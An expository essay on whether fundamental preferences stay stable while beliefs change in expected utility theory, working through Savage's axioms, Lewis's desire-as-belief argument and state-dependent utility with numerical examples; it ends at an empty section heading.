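# Do preferences change as fast as beliefs? The assumption of stable preferences in economic utility theory

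## What the stability assumption says

In economics and decision theory, a preference is an agent's ranking of one alternative above, below or level with another. Economists combine preferences with beliefs to explain what people buy, which risks they accept and what careers they enter. In the standard theory, an agent updates her beliefs with every new piece of evidence, by an amount that a mathematical rule fixes, while her fundamental preferences stay the same. In *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of the alternatives, Jacobs (2016) describes standard economic theory as taking individual preferences to be fixed and given from outside. The stability assumption, in its usual form, is that an agent's fundamental preferences stay constant, or change much more slowly than her beliefs.

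Ordinary experience seems to contradict the stability assumption. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) begins with the example of someone who wanted to be a firefighter as a child and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. Whether this example contradicts the assumption depends on which preferences the assumption covers and what "stable" means. Economists have used the word for at least four different claims.

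### One choice and two ways to reverse it

Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the standard theory with a student who is deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in has utility 20 for her. Applying and failing has utility −10, because she has wasted the effort, and not applying has utility 0. A utility function is an assignment of numbers of this kind, in which a higher number means a more preferred outcome. Her credence, or degree of belief, that the university would accept her is 0.4. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so for applying it comes to

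0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 8 − 6 = 2.

Not applying is worth 0 whatever the university would have done. An agent who maximises expected utility therefore applies.

The numbers measure the relative distances between outcomes in the student's preferences, not amounts of pleasure. Their zero point and unit are arbitrary, so if all three are doubled and then increased by 5, she still applies, now by 9 to 5. The relative distances can be inferred from the gambles she would take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits this method of measurement to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and, later, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The method is to find the lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent ranks level with the middle one. For this student, that lottery has a one-in-three chance of acceptance, so she applies if her chance is higher than that and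 doesn't if it is lower.

If she hears something discouraging and her credence in acceptance drops to 0.3, applying is worth 6 − 7 = −1. She does not apply, because her chances are now below the one in three that she required. If her credence instead stays at 0.4 but she comes to dread rejection more, so that its utility falls from −10 to −15, applying is worth 8 − 9 = −1. Again she does not apply, this time because the chance she requires has risen to three in seven, or about 43 per cent. A change in the strength of her preferences was enough to reverse the decision, even though she still ranks acceptance first, not applying second and rejection third.

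The theory's standard rule for the first change is Bayesian conditioning. Suppose the discouraging news is that the department has cut its intake. Beforehand, her credence was 0.5 that there would be a cut and 0.15 that there would be a cut and she would still get in. On learning of the cut, she rules out every possibility without a cut and rescales the rest, so her new credence in acceptance is 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3. In general, her credence Q in any proposition X after learning A equals her earlier credence P in X conditional on A, or Q(X) = P(X | A). News that the intake was safe would have raised her credence in acceptance to 0.5 and the value of applying to 5. She thought the two pieces of news equally likely. The average of the two later values, −1 and 5, is the 2 she began with, but this equality depends on her utilities staying the same.

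The second change has no such rule. The theory has no formula for calculating new utilities from the old ones and an experience, so it offers no standard for judging whether a drop from −10 to −15 is reasonable, too large or too small. The same problem arises when preferences are only ranked, without numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who ranks three brands of mustard in the order A, B, C, then tires of A and comes to prefer C to it. The new order could be C, A, B or C, B, A. The preference for C over A is compatible with both, so one also has to specify which brands moved and which kept their places. Conditioning avoids this problem because the old probabilities already determine the new credence for every proposition.

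### Where Savage put belief and where he put desire

The two changes come apart so neatly because of the way Leonard Savage set up the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He distinguished acts, states of the world and consequences. A state is a feature of the world that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, a consequence is whatever finally matters to her, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The student's problem then looks like this:

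| | University would accept (probability 0.4) | University would refuse (probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 20 | −10 |
| Do not apply | 0 | 0 |

In a decision table, the agent assigns a credence to each state (a column) and a utility to each consequence (a cell). The expected utility of an act *f* is the sum, over all states *s*, of P(*s*) × u(*f*(*s*)). New information changes the credences but never the utilities, because one of Savage's axioms, state neutrality, requires the agent to rank consequences in the same order whichever state she takes to be actual.

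Savage required a fixed ranking of consequences so that he could infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences. If she would rather have a prize depend on heads than on tails, he inferred that she thinks heads is more likely. That inference fails if the prize is worth more to her when the coin lands heads. Because the requirement was a condition for measuring belief, Savage could impose it without evidence about whether people's tastes change over the years.

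Recent work still assumes stable preferences. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) includes an axiom that new information should not change preferences between pure consequences. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) mainly studies how an agent forms a new belief when information may conflict with what she already believed. In the paper's model, her attitude to risk, which the utility function encodes, does not change.

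Strictly, an axiom like state neutrality concerns a single moment. It compares what the agent prefers supposing one state holds with what she prefers supposing another does. A claim about time also requires assuming that when she learns a fact, she moves to the preferences she already had on supposing it. Richard Jeffrey, whose rival theory gives a desirability to every proposition, built that assumption into a 1977 model of preference change, and he too kept the value of each complete possible world fixed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes.

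Savage's framework allows tastes to change. A modeller can always enter a new utility in the decision table, and Strohmaier and Messerli list two ways an agent's preferences among acts can change: through new probabilities or through a new utility function. But changing the utilities creates a second decision problem, and the theory provides no link from the first to the second.

### Derived and fundamental preferences

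The student wants to apply only because she wants a university place and thinks she has a good enough chance of getting one. If either the desire or the belief weakens enough, she no longer wants to apply. Her preference for applying is a derived preference, meaning one that an agent holds because of her other preferences and her beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a choice between two lottery tickets. At first the agent gives the left-hand ticket a 0.001 per cent chance of winning and has no reason to favour it. Then she learns that the winning number is 12345, which is the number she saw on the left-hand ticket. Her credence that this is the winning ticket jumps to 99.999 per cent (she might have misread the number), and she now strongly prefers it, though her preference for a winning ticket has not changed.

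*From Belief Change to Preference Change* (Lang and van der Torre, 2008) analyzes a similar case in more detail. A diner wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the cook made it with old fish, and no longer wants any. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the diner eats and whether the fish is fresh. Eating fresh sushi ranks first, the two outcomes without eating tie for second, and eating old sushi ranks last. At first the diner believes the fish is fresh, so the most plausible outcome of eating is eating fresh sushi, which ranks above not eating. After the news, the most plausible outcome of eating is eating old sushi, which ranks below not eating. The diner now wants not to eat, though the ranking of the four outcomes hasn't changed. Lang and van der Torre also explain this in terms of decision theory. The news changed the probabilities but not the utilities of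 the consequences, and the expected utilities of the acts changed with the probabilities.

They also notice that we can call the diner's ranking unchanged only if we describe the outcomes in enough detail to mention freshness. In a language with a word for eating but none for freshness, the only ranking anyone can state is between eating and not eating, and that ranking did change.

A preference is fundamental when it is not derived from any of the agent's other preferences; economists often call it a taste. In Savage's framework, the fundamental preferences are the rankings of consequences. In everyday life, we can find someone's fundamental preferences by asking for reasons until they have no more to give. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a woman who prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. She may be able to trace this preference to happy childhood hours with a second-hand copy of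 *Pippi Longstocking*, but she has no other preference that justifies it. A preference that is fundamental for one person may be derived for another. For example, one believer obeys God because he wants to do good and believes that God commands it, while another does good because God commands it and he wants above all to obey.

Someone who grows tired of a mustard has learned nothing new about it, so Lang and van der Torre class this as a change in the agent. Some cases are harder to classify, such as their example of Alice, who is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery, after which she cares more about quality. This can be described as a change in her circumstances or in her tastes. They leave the choice to the modeler, because it depends on whether the agent counts as part of the world.

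Derived preferences change as fast as beliefs by construction. Each percentage point drop in the student's credence immediately lowers the worth of applying by 0.3. Her ranking of the two acts need not change each time, since applying is still worth 0.5 at 35 per cent, but it flips as soon as her credence crosses one third. The dispute over stability therefore has to be about fundamental preferences.

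Information can also change underived preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a sociable person who receives a letter reporting the death of a loved one and loses all taste for company. The letter changes the person without giving any evidence that parties are a poor means to something else they wanted. So showing that a preference changed after news arrived is not enough to show that it was derived.

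### Four claims under one name

Under the strictest version of the assumption, constancy, an agent's fundamental preferences do not change at all. The student's 20, −10 and 0 would be the same at fifty as at eighteen. Jacobs observes that a person's willingness to trade ice cream for winter boots can change between January and July while prices and income stay the same, and that this would surprise hardly anyone. Such a change would refute constancy if the fundamental preferences were for goods. A defender of constancy therefore has to say they are for something like bodily comfort, which ice cream and boots serve differently in different weather.

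A weaker version of the assumption allows preferences to change, provided they change slowly compared with beliefs. This justifies holding the student's utilities fixed during the weeks in which she finds out about her chances, but not over a career. Credences run from 0 to 1, while utilities have no natural unit, so their rates of change can't be compared directly. A comparison needs a shared measure, such as how often each kind of change reverses a choice over the same period.

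Exogeneity is a different kind of claim because it concerns the theory, not the agent. Preferences are exogenous when a theory takes them as inputs and does not explain them. They may still change often, just as the oil price does in the many economic models that take it as given. In 1971, C. C. von Weizsäcker distinguished two kinds of influence on taste, in a passage reproduced in Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*. Some influences have little to do with the variables economists study, and economists may acknowledge them without analysing them further. Others, including advertising, other people's consumption and the consumer's own past purchases, arise inside the economy, and a model that ignores them may predict wrongly.

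The remaining version is uniformity, the claim that everyone has the same fundamental preferences. Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus* (1977) combines it with constancy, arguing that economists do best to treat tastes as unchanging and universal.

Constancy implies slow drift, but the four claims are otherwise independent. Everyone could share the same tastes and change them at the same time, or two people could have different tastes all their lives without either of them changing. Evidence that tastes vary widely between people therefore counts against uniformity but not against constancy. The claims are still often made together, as in Jacobs's one-line description of the standard theory, and it is easy to mistake a decision not to explain tastes for a finding that they don't change.

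### Why economists take wants as given

Milton Friedman defended the practice in modest terms. Economic theory largely takes wants as fixed, he wrote, and "this is primarily a case of division of labor". Psychologists study how wants form, and economists work out what follows from any given set of them. In the longer extract in Albert and Hahnel, he adds that this abstraction, like any other, must be justified by the understanding it gives and the predictions it makes possible.

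This argument supports treating wants as exogenous, not as constant or uniform, and it would hold even if psychologists found that wants change daily. But it does require that the two jobs can be separated. Albert and Hahnel accept Friedman's test but deny the separation. They agree that tastes change, and they think economists should concern themselves with it because what people consume and the work they do shape what they later want. A child who takes piano lessons is more likely to prefer classical concerts as an adult. An economist who traces the consequences of a given set of wants will therefore find that they include a different set of wants. This hardly matters for a forecast of next month's ticket sales, but Albert and Hahnel want to compare whole economic systems by the welfare they produce, and Friedman's division of labour looks much less safe for that purpose.

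Economists have long tended to think that preferences change very slowly compared with beliefs. Lang and van der Torre contrast the huge literature on belief change, where there is some general agreement about the main operations, with the much sparser literature on preference change. The economists' view may help explain this gap, because a theory of how preferences ought to change has little use if they barely change.

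The same effect probably came from an older empiricist view that beliefs have something like a logical basis in experience, so people can revise them well or badly, whereas desires come from irrational or bodily processes and are simply given. David Hume gave this view its classic form when he argued that reason alone can never move the will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, his followers concluded that one can criticise a preference only for inconsistency or for its dependence on other preferences and beliefs, and in the second case the fault may lie in a false belief.

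The view about how fast preferences change is an estimate that measurement could overturn, and it is independent of the picture of desire. According to that picture, there would be no rules for revising fundamental preferences even if they changed every hour.

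## Whether desires can be independent of beliefs

Hume's view that experience can correct beliefs but not desires rests on three premises. The first is that beliefs represent the world, so evidence can show that they are mistaken. The second is that desires don't represent anything, so evidence can't show that they are mistaken. The third is that experience gives a person reason to revise a state of mind only by showing that it is mistaken. If all three are true, experience can give her reason to change her beliefs and the preferences she derives from them, but never her fundamental preferences.

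### Hume's asymmetry

Hume wrote that a desire does not contain "any representative quality". In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) reject the most influential modern version of this idea. In this version, a belief ought to match the world, whereas someone with a desire tries to make the world match it. Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on both lists but the shopper has put margarine in his basket, he should change the basket and the detective should change his notes.

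The premise about beliefs is the safest of the three, but evidence alone does not settle what to believe. On hearing of the smaller intake, the student moved to a credence of 0.3. An applicant with different earlier credences could have moved to 0.1 on the same news. Conditioning permits both, because it only requires later credences to be consistent with earlier ones. In the manuscript *Framing Decision Problems*, Richard Bradley argues that rationality requires only consistency. In his view, someone who overlooks available evidence has a fault, but she is irrational only if her beliefs conflict with the evidence she recognises. Preferences must be consistent too, because an agent's ranking of acts must fit the value she gives to their consequences. Bradley has even proposed rules similar to conditioning for revising preferences. So consistency does not separate beliefs from desires as sharply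 as Hume's argument requires.

We can test the premise about desires with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday, though he knows that they will feel just the same. Parfit thinks the man's preferences are irrational because he has decisive reason not to have them. Bradley argues that unless the man accepts that pains on Tuesday should count equally, he is consistent, and no more irrational than someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry just because it is chocolate. But Bradley allows that the man may be mistaken, since "being wrong is not the same as being irrational". A strict Humean can't allow this. If a fundamental preference can be mistaken, there is something for it to be mistaken about, and a person might discover the mistake even though consistency would never have forced her to change.

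Bradley imagines a hedonist who considers cassoulet on a cool evening the greatest of pleasures. A critic might say that he has never properly tried freshly grilled sea bass by the sea on a warm evening. One good dinner could then give him a reason to change his ranking. A Humean can reply that his taste for cassoulet was derived from a preference for pleasure, and that the dinner corrected a belief about where pleasure lies. This reply works for a hedonist, who has said that he wants food for pleasure. But if someone has no such theory and simply comes to like fish more after eating it, the reply requires that all her tastes rest on a single underlying preference for enjoyment, which would need a separate argument.

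### Binmore's Aesop principle

Some Humeans go further and hold that beliefs do not constrain desires at all. The economist Ken Binmore's version of this is what he calls Aesop's principle: preferences, beliefs and assessments of what is feasible should all be independent of one another. The name recalls the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. (Philosophers call preferences that shrink in this way to fit what is available "adaptive".)

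Taken literally, the principle conflicts with decision theory, because derived preferences depend on beliefs. Binmore notes that objections are easy to find, and Bradley takes him to apply the principle only to intrinsic preferences. Binmore counts a preference as intrinsic if nothing that could happen would change it. Bradley thinks this is too strong, because a blow to the head could change any preference, so he counts a preference as intrinsic if nothing the agent could *learn* would change it. Bradley's liking for a local Italian restaurant is not intrinsic in this sense, because it depends on his belief that the cooking is still good. A preference can also be partly intrinsic. Bradley walks his dog because they both need the exercise and because he enjoys it. If neither of them needed the exercise, he would still go, though less often and not in foul weather.

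With this restriction, Aesop's principle is true almost by definition, since independence from belief is now part of what "intrinsic" means. Bradley sees no reason to think that anyone has intrinsic preferences. People want to be wealthy, attractive and healthy in a wide range of circumstances, but not if others would envy them enough to kill them, or if it meant great suffering. He says even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs, since someone who learned that the chocolate contained a nut she was allergic to would choose strawberry.

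A defender of intrinsic preferences can answer by describing the alternatives more fully. Perhaps nothing could change her preference for chocolate that is safe, honestly made and harms nobody. Savage similarly suggested that consequences should include everything that matters to the agent, so that no further news could affect their value. But nobody could write out such a description, and nobody chooses between alternatives described so fully. The preferences that people act on and economists try to measure concern things such as ice cream and income under ordinary descriptions, and news can still change them. Bradley adds that decision theory doesn't need intrinsic preferences. It requires an agent's preferences for acts to fit the value she gives to their consequences, but that value need not be unconditional or permanent.

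### Preferences that rest on no other preference

Strohmaier and Messerli accept that any preference may be sensitive to new information, but they deny that this makes fundamental preferences impossible. They define a preference as fundamental if no other preference, together with the agent's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. To ground a preference is to determine it without causing it. Once the lottery player knows that the left-hand ticket is the winning one, her preference for the winning ticket grounds her preference for the left-hand ticket. It also justifies that preference, because it gives her a reason for it by the standards of decision theory. Strohmaier and Messerli assume that grounding and justification coincide in a mind that is working well. If someone's preference for Bowie over the Bee Gees grounded a preference for studying mathematics over sociology, and none of her beliefs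 connected the two, her reasoning would have gone wrong.

This definition fits the sociable person who lost her taste for company after reading the letter about a death. Her preference was not intrinsic in the sense Bradley discusses, because something she learned changed it. But it was still fundamental if she had never wanted company for the sake of anything else. The news changed her preference much as a blow to the head might have.

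Someone who shares Bradley's doubts could describe the case differently. Perhaps she had only wanted company in a life that included the person who died, and she learned from the letter that this condition no longer held. To choose between the descriptions, we need to know something about what she was like before. If she would have predicted that she'd want no parties after such a loss, her preference was probably conditional all along. If she would have expected to want her friends around her more than ever, the news seems to have changed her taste.

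Strohmaier and Messerli also distinguish two ways of reading Bradley's examples. He may mean only that people want different things in different situations, which is compatible with fundamental preferences that change. Or he may mean that every preference already depends on other preferences and beliefs. They reject this second view with a regress argument. If every preference rested on another, the chain of reasons would either go on forever or return to its start. A brain can hold only finitely many preferences, although it might store a procedure for producing more, a possibility Strohmaier and Messerli leave aside. In a circular chain, someone might prefer a career in philosophy to one in finance because she prefers thought to money, and prefer thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance. They think that in ordinary conversation people would stop before closing the circle.

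Some preferences have more than one kind of support. A citizen may prefer democracy to authoritarian rule for its own sake and also because she believes democracies fight corruption better. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest describing her case either as a single preference that would survive the loss of its supporting reasons, or as two preferences with the same content.

If the regress argument works, every chain of preferences ends somewhere, but not necessarily with the tastes in an economist's model. The last preference might also rest on a belief. The philosopher, for example, might say that she prefers thought to money because she believes thought is better. Her preference counts as fundamental because no other preference supports it, but it might change as soon as the belief did.

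### Lewis's test of desire as belief

In *Desire as belief* (1988), David Lewis examined the idea that some desires are beliefs about what is good. He began with a case that an opponent of Hume might use. A philosophy department has to choose between two job candidates. One is your friend and would be a pleasant colleague. The other is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote against your friend because you believe it would be good for the better philosopher to get the job, and this belief seems to have moved you against all your desires. A Humean would say that you must also have wanted to do what is good. An anti-Humean can answer that believing it good was already a way of wanting it.

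Lewis turned the anti-Humean answer into an equation. The Desire-as-Belief thesis holds that the desirability of a proposition A, written V(A), always equals the agent's credence that A is good:

V(A) = P(A is good).

In the simplest version, goodness is all or nothing and desirability runs from 0 to 1. Lewis took his account of desirability from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. A proposition can be true in many possible worlds, each a complete way things might be, and each world *w* has a fixed utility u(*w*). The desirability of A is an average of the utilities of the worlds, each weighted by its probability given A:

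V(A) = the sum, over all worlds *w*, of P(*w* | A) × u(*w*).

Now suppose the agent learns that A is true and nothing else. She rules out every world in which A is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. But V(A) was already an average over just those others, so it stays the same. Call this invariance. The thesis must also hold after she has learned A, when her credence that A is good is P(A is good | A). So

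P(A is good | A) = new V(A) = old V(A) = P(A is good).

The two ends of this chain imply that A and "A is good" are probabilistically independent, so the truth of A is no evidence either way about whether A is good. The thesis has to hold in every rational state of belief, so the two must remain independent whatever the agent might learn.

Suppose a colleague who missed the meeting has credence 1/2 that the better philosopher got the job and credence 1/2 that this would be good, and treats the two as independent. If the head of department then tells him that at least one of these is true, without saying which, they are no longer independent for him.

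| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| She got the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She got the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She did not get it, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She did not get it, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

His credence that her getting the job is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but conditional on her getting the job, it is still 1/2, because the news ruled out only a possibility in which she didn't get it. For the same reason, the desirability of her getting the job stays at 1/2, though the thesis requires it to be 2/3. Independence would also have failed if he had learned instead that "she gets the job" and "her getting the job is good" were not both true. His credence that her getting the job is good would then have fallen to 1/3, but conditional on her getting it, to zero.

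This argument is close to the simpler proof that Lewis published in a 1996 sequel. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that his original proof used a more general form of updating, which allows evidence to shift credences without making anything certain. They also point out that replacing equality with near-equality or proportionality does not rescue the thesis, because the difference between the two sides can be large in either direction. The argument requires the agent to start with nonzero credence in all four possibilities, so the exceptions are trivial. Williams (2010) remarks in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that a thesis that holds only when an agent has completely ruled out one of these possibilities already has a problem.

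### Ways to avoid the contradiction

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed a different equation, in which the desirability of A equals the agent's credence that A is good *given* A. In the colleague's case, both sides equal 1/2 before and after the news. However, his overall opinion about whether the appointment is good no longer determines how much he wants it. After the news, he thinks the appointment is more likely than not to be good, yet he wants it no more than before. Lewis answered that Price's equation amounts to saying that an agent wants A to the degree that she expects something objectively good to happen if A is true. Rational people with the same evidence and the same starting credences would then all have the same desires. Lewis had wanted to test a milder opponent of Hume, who allows such people's desires to differ.

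Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the Desire-as-Belief thesis leads to something like Price's thesis. According to Campbell, if Desire-as-Belief is true, the credence that A is good must equal the credence, given A, that a good state of affairs obtains. Conditioning on A a second time changes nothing, so independence always holds, and it is a mistake to treat A and "A is good" as logically separate propositions, as the table does. But this defence needs a proposition whose credence equals a conditional credence in every state of belief, and Lewis had argued in earlier work on conditionals that no such proposition exists. Campbell replies that those results are controversial and that appealing to them would be a different argument, but the thesis would still depend on a proposition that may not exist.

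John Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this problem by not requiring a proposition of that kind. He holds that both sides should accept that a rational person desires things to the extent of their expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. Beliefs about the good still determine desires, but they are beliefs about how good complete outcomes are. Williams observes that an anti-Humean would naturally want more, such as an account of how believing that it is good to give this money to charity can move someone to give it. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, also shows that Broome's version is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

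In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggest changing the measure of desire. Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome the news of A would be, while causal decision theory evaluates A by what would happen if the agent brought it about. These can differ. For example, if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald *hadn't* shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. On the causal measure, the value of A can change when the agent learns A, so invariance fails and the proof no longer works.

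Byrne and Hájek's proposal gives up Lewis's distinction between what we want to be true and what we have reason to do. Lewis illustrated the difference with Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave an open box containing a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already settled. But Williams notes that someone who woke the next day with no memory of her choice might well hope she had taken only one. Williams also restores the contradiction for several versions of causal decision theory. One argument considers an agent who knows the objective chances and sets her credences by them, then applies the same reasoning to the chances of A and of "A is good". Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the refutation may apply only to extremely idealised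 agents, or that decision theory may be unable to express anti-Humeanism at all.

Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" vary with the agent's state of mind. If "A is good" means roughly "I approve of A", it may express a different proposition after the colleague's credences change, so his desire need no longer match his credence in the proposition that rose to 2/3. Judgements of value then lack a fixed subject matter. When you call the appointment good and I deny it, we may both be speaking truly, and there may be no fact that we disagree about. Hájek and Pettit reply that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval suggests that one of them has made a mistake, which gives them something to discuss. Lewis thought this defence too easy, because nothing made the shifting proposition deserve to be called objective goodness. On the simplest subjectivist reading, the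 agent's belief is about her own attitude, so she is hardly learning what is valuable and then coming to want it.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "good" fixed but separate factual questions from evaluative ones. They treat each possible world as a pair, with one part giving all the facts and the other all the truths about value, and multiply the probabilities of the two parts to get the world's probability. As a result, learning a plain fact never changes a credence about value. The thesis, invariance and independence can then hold together for purely factual propositions whose goodness is a purely evaluative matter, even after further factual evidence. This approach does not cover what the head of department told the colleague, because that news mixes an appointment with a judgement of value. Williams raises a related doubt about whether anyone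 could receive such news on its own, without changing any of her other opinions about what is good.

Bradley and List's separation requires giving up the idea that facts can be evidence about what is good. Where it holds, desires match beliefs about the good perfectly, as Hume's opponents want. But factual evidence never changes those beliefs, so it never changes the desires or gives people a reason to revise them. This is an odd result for anyone who hoped that experience would guide desire.

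When facts do bear on value, Bradley and List would rather give up invariance. In their example, a decathlete who expects to do badly in the 100 metres and well in the high jump prefers scoring rules that favour jumpers. If she learned that she would sprint well, she might prefer rules that favour sprinters. So a change in her beliefs about the facts can change which complete worlds she prefers, even though each world already includes both her results and the scoring rules. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) go further and argue that invariance conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used. In that theory, a proposition the agent is already certain of has a desirability of zero because it is no longer news, so learning A will usually change how desirable A is. Giving up invariance does not save Lewis's original thesis, because Stefánsson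 and Bradley refute every version with only two levels of goodness without assuming invariance. Versions that link desire to expected goodness across many levels are consistent, provided that the content of propositions about value can shift.

### What Lewis held fixed

Lewis's result rules out an exact and permanent match between a degree of desire and the credence in one fixed proposition, for an agent who conditions on whatever she learns. Derived preferences can still change with beliefs, and people can still come to want things, sooner or later, because they have come to think them good.

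The proof is also poor evidence that fundamental preferences are stable, because it assumes that they are. Williams says explicitly that the utility of each complete world stays the same throughout. An anti-Humean might object that learning what is good should change those utilities, so that once the colleague became convinced that the appointment was good, he would value every world in which it happened more highly. Lewis answered that a complete world already includes the truth about what is good in it, so an agent valuing that world does not need to consult her own opinions about the good. On his view, when she changes her mind about what is good, she changes only her credences about which world is actual.

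Bradley and List's decathlon example casts doubt on this answer, but it also shows that whether a change of mind counts as a change in beliefs or in utilities depends on how the possible worlds are described. If the worlds include facts about value, the colleague's beliefs have changed and his utilities stay fixed. If they include only who got the job and what happened afterwards, his utilities have changed. His vote at the next meeting could be the same on either description.

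## Telling a change of taste from a change of belief

Someone who saw only how the colleague voted could not tell whether his beliefs or his utilities had changed. Economists often have the same problem, because they see only what people buy, insure and bet on. In expected utility theory, these choices depend on credences multiplied by utilities, so a change in either could explain a change in choice.

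### Two readings of the same bets

Suppose an agent is betting on whether a factory will stay open, and her utility for money is the number of pounds she receives. At first she is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if the factory stays open and one that pays £10 if it closes, so she gives the two states equal weight. A month later she values the first ticket four times as highly as the second, as if the weights were now 0.8 and 0.2.

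The natural explanation is that she has become more confident that the factory will stay open. Another possible explanation is that her credences are still 0.5 each, but every pound is now worth 1.6 times as much to her if the factory stays open and 0.4 times as much if it closes.

| | £10 if it stays open | £10 if it closes |
|---|---|---|
| New credences, old utilities | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
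| Old credences, new utilities | 0.5 × 16 = 8 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

The two explanations also imply the same choices about every other bet on the factory, because 0.5 × 1.6 is 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.2. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) gives the general rule that choices that fit credences P also fit any other credences, Q, that give every state some probability, provided the utilities in each state *s* are multiplied by P(*s*) ÷ Q(*s*). Credences of 0.4 and 0.6 would fit her bets too, with multipliers of 2 and one third, and would mean that she has become *less* confident that the factory will stay open.

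As Baccelli points out, an observer could use this recipe to assign the same credences to everyone who obeys Savage's axioms and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to utility. The observer could do the same with one person over time, holding her credences fixed and treating every response to news as a change of taste. This reverses the stability assumption, and nobody would find it plausible. But her bets are consistent with it, so they can't establish the usual view that news changes her beliefs and not her tastes.

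### What Savage's axioms exclude

Savage intended two of his axioms to keep utility independent of the state. His third axiom, state neutrality, requires consequences to be ranked the same way in every state. His fourth requires that the size of a prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet it on. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) examines how much these axioms exclude by considering Mr Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. An observer wants to infer his credence in her survival from his bets. If she lives, the utility of *x* dollars to him is *x*. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change this.

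If his wife died, Mr Smith might renounce worldly goods, so that the utility of *x* dollars became −*x*. He would then prefer less money to more in that state, which violates the third axiom. Or he might become more cautious, so that the utility became √*x*, which violates the fourth. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to live or die. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on some event of probability 0.1 that can happen only if she lives (worth 0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (worth 0.5 × √100 = 5). With $9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death (worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5) than on the other event (worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would get different answers at the two stakes.

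If grief at her death only halved his enjoyment of money, he would violate neither axiom. He would still rank sums of money in the same order, and the size of the stake would never change which event he bet on. But if his real credence in her survival were one half, he would value a bet on her survival twice as highly as an equal bet on her death, and Savage's method would put his credence at two thirds. If he were so devastated that no amount of money mattered, he would again satisfy the axioms, and the method would imply that he thought her death impossible.

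Savage's axioms do not exclude the second reading of the factory bets, because it is of the same kind as Mr Smith's halved enjoyment. To exclude it, we have to choose to represent the agent with a utility function that is the same in every state. The axioms guarantee that such a function exists and that only one set of credences goes with it, here 0.8 and 0.2, but they do not show that these are her actual credences. That she can be represented this way is a finding, since her bets could have ruled it out, as the cautious Mr Smith's would. Choosing this representation over others that fit her bets equally well is a convention. Baccelli quotes Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane as saying that state-independent utility "cannot be explicated in the language of bets".

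### When money is worth more in one state

Utility is state-dependent when the value of an outcome varies with the state in which the agent receives it. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may or may not recover within a year. She values extra money more if he recovers. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She would lose $10,000 if he recovered and gain $90,000 if he didn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think recovery nine times as likely as paralysis, so her credence in recovery is 0.9. But if a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers, the same indifference implies a credence of 9/11, or about 0.82.

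If she were willing to pay more for the insurance six months later, she might have become more pessimistic, or she might have come to care more about having money if he stayed paralysed. An insurer who only wanted to predict how much cover she would buy would not need to know which. Tsakas points out that the difference would matter to someone who wanted to use her credence for something else, such as predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer.

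Jacques Drèze noticed the problem in 1961. Insurance economists routinely let the utility of money depend on health. Robert Aumann sketched a version of Mr Smith's case in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971, which Drèze published in 1987. Savage admitted in his reply that the problem was serious, but he was willing to put up with it until someone found a better approach.

Savage's remedy was again to describe consequences more fully, so that "$50 and she is alive" and "$50 and she has died" count as different. But his theorem also requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy lemonade for the weekend. If "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is one of the consequences, she must have a preference about an act that has this consequence when the weather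 is cold. Baccelli adds that the remedy goes too far, because it redescribes every case of state-dependent utility as state-independent, including those that insurance economists find useful.

### Evidence beyond ordinary bets

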